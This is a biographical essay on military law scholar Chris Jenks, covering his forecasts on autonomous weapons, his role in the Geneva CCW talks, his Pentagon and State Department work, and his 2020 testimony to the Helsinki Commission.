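### Swarms and supply trucks

In *The Gathering Swarm* (2017), Jenks developed his earlier forecast that defensive swarms would lead states to build offensive ones. He wrote that the wide use of autonomous weapons in direct combat was a matter of "when, not if", and explained why an outright ban was unlikely. He suggested that resistance might weaken as people who trust their lives to driverless cars and robotic surgery came to see the risks of autonomous weapons differently, though he left open whether they would accept those risks.

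The slides for *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons* list this idea as "Desensitization/Placebo?" under advances in civil society. The placebo may therefore be the comfort people take from familiar machines, as well as the sailor beside the Phalanx gun. In the slides, Jenks also predicted that states would develop these weapons for water first, then high altitude, then land, starting where the risk to civilians was lowest.

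That order looks doubtful now. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces had used drones and other loitering munitions against retreating fighters and convoys in 2020, and that the weapons' makers had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any had killed someone while operating autonomously. Still, this was a land war, and the weapons were small and fairly cheap. Jenks had predicted cheap drones, but he seems to have underestimated how soon armies would use them against people.

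In December 2018 Jenks wrote about the functions he had asked the Geneva delegates to set aside. In a post on the ICRC's law blog, he and Rain Liivoja, another scholar of military law, discussed Article 57(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war. Article 57(1) requires armed forces to take "constant care" in military operations to spare civilians and civilian objects. Many lawyers read it as an introduction to the rest of the article, which concerns precautions in attack. Jenks and Liivoja argued that it is a separate duty that applies beyond attacks, because "military operations" include any movement or manoeuvre with a view to combat.

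A driverless supply truck therefore comes under the rule even though it attacks nobody. Its designers must take care that it does not run people over, and an army must consider civilians before relying on it. The two also suggested that if driverless trucks became safer than remotely driven ones, an army that owned them might at some point have a legal duty to use them.

A reader who commented below the post was doubtful. He thought states would more readily accept a duty to carefully use the equipment they have than a duty to buy better equipment. Jenks and Liivoja had left open whether states have a duty to buy it.

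They also warned that a future treaty might forbid some autonomous functions while Additional Protocol I required others. I don't find this very worrying, because a state could obey both rules by letting software drive a truck and leaving the decision to fire to a person. The rules would conflict only if the treaty's drafters restricted "autonomy" in general, which Jenks had urged them not to do. The argument also applies only to parties to the protocol, and the United States is not one.

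### The 2016 forecast

In December 2016 Jenks predicted that regulation was unlikely. That month the CCW's member states set up a formal group of experts, and Russia, which had thought this premature, did not block it. According to Arms Control Today's *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban*, the group's initial tasks included developing a working definition. Wareham called the decision to set up the group a breakthrough, though she wanted faster progress.

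For years afterwards, Jenks's forecast looked more accurate than her optimism. In 2018, as he and Liivoja noted on the ICRC's blog, the group affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", the first being that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons. The CCW's member states endorsed eleven principles in 2019, but these are not legally binding, and the talks went on for years without producing a treaty.

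The principle that existing law applies to these weapons sets no new limits on them, so it is hardly the regulation the campaign wanted. His narrower prediction in *The Gathering Swarm*, that an outright ban was unlikely, was safer. The United States and Russia are among the states most likely to build these weapons, and both have resisted binding rules, so supporters of a ban would have to persuade them or proceed without them.

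## What government work has he done since joining SMU?

Jenks went back to government work soon after he joined SMU, at first in short jobs alongside his teaching. According to his SMU CV, he advised the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2013 on reforming the security forces of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He reviewed the Army's field manual on the law of land warfare in 2014 and advised a Defense Department school on its legal curriculum in 2016.

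In 2017 he took leave from SMU to spend a year at the Pentagon as Special Counsel to the General Counsel, the Defense Department's chief lawyer. Eric Jensen had held the post the year before, according to Texas Tech University. Jensen had co-written the 2013 reply to Goodman with Jenks, and both men had been chief of the Army's International Law Branch before becoming law professors. The job looks like a one-year appointment for academics the department already knew, though two cases are not many. Jenks received a medal for exceptional public service, which his CV lists as the department's third-highest award of that kind.

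### The American position in Geneva

That year Jenks served twice on the US delegation to the CCW's group of experts on autonomous weapons, according to the American Law Institute. A 2024 biography from Texas Tech University mentions "several sessions", so he may have gone again later.

The United States opposed a ban on autonomous weapons. In a working paper of March 2018, it argued that autonomy could spare civilians, for example through munitions that make themselves safe if they miss their target. Kelley Sayler, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, summarised the American position at a hearing in January 2020, recorded in the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *AI, UAVs, Hypersonics, and Autonomous Systems* (2021). She said the government considered a ban premature because such weapons might be more precise than others and so help armed forces obey the law.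 It also held that the accountability rules for other weapons would apply to autonomous ones. Manufacturers would be liable for defects, and commanders would have to check that using the weapon in the particular surroundings was lawful.

A delegate speaks for the government, so these arguments are not evidence of what Jenks himself thought. He has made similar ones under his own name, but he and the government differed on whether lethal autonomous weapons already existed. The United States had told the 2016 Geneva meeting that they did not, and Sayler said at the hearing that the country was not known to be developing them. Jenks, who testified beside her and used nearly the same definition, said, "They are here, they have been here."

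### Advising the Pentagon, criticising the president

Jenks returned to SMU in 2018 but kept working for the Pentagon. His CV lists him as a consultant to the General Counsel from 2019 to 2021. In 2019 he also worked with the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts then drafting ethical principles for the military's use of AI, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. His biographies do not describe what he contributed to either.

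He was advising a government that had a stake in autonomous weapons while he argued in public against banning them, which raises a fair question about his independence. His publication list offers mixed evidence. It has no blog posts or newspaper articles between August 2017 and December 2018, a gap that covers most or all of his year as Special Counsel. Afterwards he wrote freely and often criticized the president.

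In May 2019 Donald Trump pardoned a former Army officer convicted of killing an Iraqi prisoner, and the press reported that more pardons might follow, including for men who had not yet stood trial. Jenks, who had prosecuted soldiers in Iraq, responded on 30 May with an article on the website Just Security, arguing in its title that "preemptive pardons for battlefield crimes undercut military justice and military effectiveness". A pardon before trial would stop a court-martial from deciding whether the accused was guilty. That November Trump pardoned an officer awaiting trial for murder.

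Jenks published another article in May 2020, while he was a Pentagon consultant, accusing Trump of turning the government's ethics rules upside down. In September 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Later that month Jenks and his co-authors submitted legal observations to the court, at the judges' invitation, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda.

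So he was willing to criticise the president in public while advising the president's Defense Department. But the pardons article defended the military's courts. He took the military's side again in the summer of 2020, when he and Geoffrey Corn opposed a Senate proposal to take the decision to prosecute serious crimes away from commanders. They called it a solution in search of a problem. In December 2021, Congress nevertheless gave that decision to independent military prosecutors for sexual assault, murder and some other crimes. Jenks's record shows his independence from politicians more clearly than from the armed forces, and we can't tell from it how freely he could have criticised American policy on autonomous weapons.

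### Testimony to the Helsinki Commission

On 22 January 2020, Jenks testified in Arlington, Texas, before the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, usually called the Helsinki Commission. The commission, made up mostly of members of Congress, monitors the 1975 Helsinki Accords on security and human rights. Representative Marc Veasey presided, joined by Representatives Colin Allred and Ron Wright.

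Jenks began with the talks in Geneva. The CCW exists to restrict particular types of weapon, he said, but autonomy is a "technological descriptor" that applies to many weapons and even more civilian products. As a result, he argued, delegates had spent years talking past each other. He suggested that the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki Accords, should take up the subject as well.

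He later explained that the CCW's 125 member states were too varied to reach a productive outcome, citing the Vatican and Costa Rica, which has no army. A smaller group might make faster progress, but the OSCE has 57 members, including the Vatican and Russia, and decides by consensus. It also doesn't include China, whose weapons exports worried Allred.

He then repeated his charge that campaigners had caused a moral panic, this time citing a picture of a robotic weapon and a child holding a teddy bear. He said the campaign had made "autonomy" a dirty word, so that some countries avoided admitting that they had or were developing autonomous weapons.

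He went further in his written statement, where he called developing and using AI and autonomous systems "a legal and moral imperative" and said sweeping regulation was premature. His moral argument was that such systems might reduce civilian casualties, help investigators establish what happened after a suspected violation, and automatically share information about unexploded munitions.

The legal argument was weaker. Jenks relied on the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I and the example of driverless vehicles, as he and Liivoja had in 2018. The duty might oblige a European ally to use a safer truck, but it doesn't oblige the United States, which is outside the protocol, to build a weapon that selects its own targets. Later in the statement, Jenks claimed only that there "may well be a legal duty".

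He also criticised the Pentagon, mainly for being too hierarchical to use the new technology well. Air strikes, for example, depend on an air tasking order, a plan that passes through several levels of command. Jenks asked the commission to imagine that troops needed air support when an enemy had cut communications between those levels, and that AI systems could do part of the planning. He doubted that the department would reorganise itself for such a war. Congress might have to force it to, as it had with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which made the services work together more closely after the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran.

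The same example gives supporters of a ban a reason to worry, because a commander who cannot communicate with a weapon cannot call it off. Jenks treated lost communications as a problem of military organisation and did not discuss how they would affect human control.

### His answers to questions

Veasey asked about ethics and human rights. Jenks said that more discriminate weapons would be an ethical gain, but he worried that governments would use force more readily if their own troops were not at risk, especially if they could also deny responsibility. He also worried about police and security services using autonomous machines for surveillance and crowd control in countries without American constitutional protections.

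He was less receptive to the argument that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. He said that in Iraq he had never met a wounded American who "felt better about having been shot by a person". But those soldiers had never been shot by an autonomous weapon, so they couldn't compare the two. The dignity argument is also mainly about whether a person should weigh the decision to take a life, and how the victim feels afterwards doesn't settle that.

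Wright asked all three witnesses which technology frightened them most. Jenks chose constant surveillance and described a drone that follows a person everywhere. Another witness, the University of Texas historian William Inboden, shared that fear but added a weapon entirely outside human control, which Jenks had not mentioned.

Allred said he had "a few more concerns" than Jenks about fully autonomous weapons, because removing the human removes a moment of discretion. He asked how to keep such weapons from spreading to hostile states and armed groups. Jenks replied that the circular debate in Geneva had prevented serious discussion of export controls on AI and autonomy. He said these controls would be hard to design because they would have to cover lines of code. Sayler said compliance would also be hard to check, because the same machine can have a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous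 mode that differ only in software. Inspectors would therefore need to see code that governments and companies keep secret.

In the last question, an engineering student asked whom to blame when an autonomous weapon goes wrong. Sayler summarised the debate on accountability. Jenks left the question unanswered and repeated his forecast that these weapons would appear first under water and last on land. He added that they might never reach cities, which might make the question less urgent.

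He didn't mention his proposal in "False Rubicons" for a moratorium on weapons designed to kill people. Nobody asked about it, and he may still have supported it, but members of Congress who heard only this testimony would not have known that he had ever favoured such a limit.

The audience also heard little about his government work. Veasey introduced him as a former assistant to the Pentagon's General Counsel. Neither that introduction nor Jenks's written statement mentioned his consultancy or his place on the delegation to Geneva, although the statement praised the delegation for "significantly advanc[ing]" the talks. The statement also commended the Defense Innovation Board and the AI commission without noting that he had worked with both. None of this was secret, but knowing it would have helped the audience judge his praise.

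### Naval research and the State Department

Jenks spent the 2021–2022 academic year as a resident fellow in autonomy and AI at the Center for Naval Analysis, a research organisation in Arlington, Virginia, that works for the Navy. In August 2022 he and his co-authors completed a report called "Optimizing Classification of Intelligent Autonomous Systems". Its title suggests that it may deal with how to sort such systems into categories, the problem that had held up the Geneva talks. According to SMU's faculty page, only US government agencies may read the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with his published work.

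During the fellowship, he gave a public talk for the Geneva Academy in March 2022. He divided autonomous weapons into "high end" and "over the counter" and discussed how each might affect the law of war and export controls.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he wrote mostly about war crimes trials. His posts for the Lieber Institute include a three-part series on Ukraine's prosecutions of Russian prisoners of war and on the Atrocity Crimes Advisory Group, which the United States, the European Union and Britain set up in May 2022 to help Ukrainian prosecutors. Such trials need care because the law of armed conflict protects captured soldiers from prosecution merely for fighting, but not for war crimes.

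In April 2022 he also published an opinion article about a loophole that let foreign war criminals live safely in the United States. At the time, American courts could try a war crime committed abroad only if the victim or the perpetrator was American or served in the US armed forces. Jenks had spoken about widening the law at the State Department's Office of Global Criminal Justice as early as January 2013. Congress passed a bill to widen it in December 2022, and the bill became law the next month.

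He later joined that office, which works on accountability for atrocities. Texas Tech gives his title as senior adviser on international humanitarian law, while Lawfare calls him a senior policy adviser. He also represented the United States in the UN General Assembly's legal committee when it discussed draft articles for a treaty on crimes against humanity. According to an undated page from George Washington University, where he has taught the law of war, he also worked at the Department of Homeland Security while on leave from SMU. His mid-2022 CV lists neither job, so both probably began after that.

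He continued to write about military AI. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which he co-wrote for the Lieber Institute, is about a non-binding declaration that the United States drafted and 32 states had endorsed by 1 November 2023. *The U.S. DoD Replicator Initiative and the Acquisition Process for Autonomous Weapons* (January 2024) is about the Pentagon's purchasing. Under Replicator, announced in August 2023, the Pentagon planned to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, all cheap enough to lose in battle. It used the word "autonomy" to advertise the programme, though Jenks had complained in 2020 that governments were afraid of the word.

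### His current posts

By autumn 2024 Jenks was Senior Law of War Advisor to the Army's JAG Corps, according to Texas Tech's biography. Lawfare and Texas Tech University's *Advisory Group* page also list the post as current, but neither listing is dated.

It is unclear whether he still holds the Army position. In August 2026, SMU's page listed him as an affiliate research professor and did not mention the Army. But the page also omits his year as Special Counsel, so the omission doesn't suggest that he has left. The "affiliate" title would suit someone whose main job is elsewhere.

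The Army post brings him closer to decisions about weapons than his academic work did, because he advises the Judge Advocate General, who is responsible for reviewing whether the Army's new weapons are lawful.
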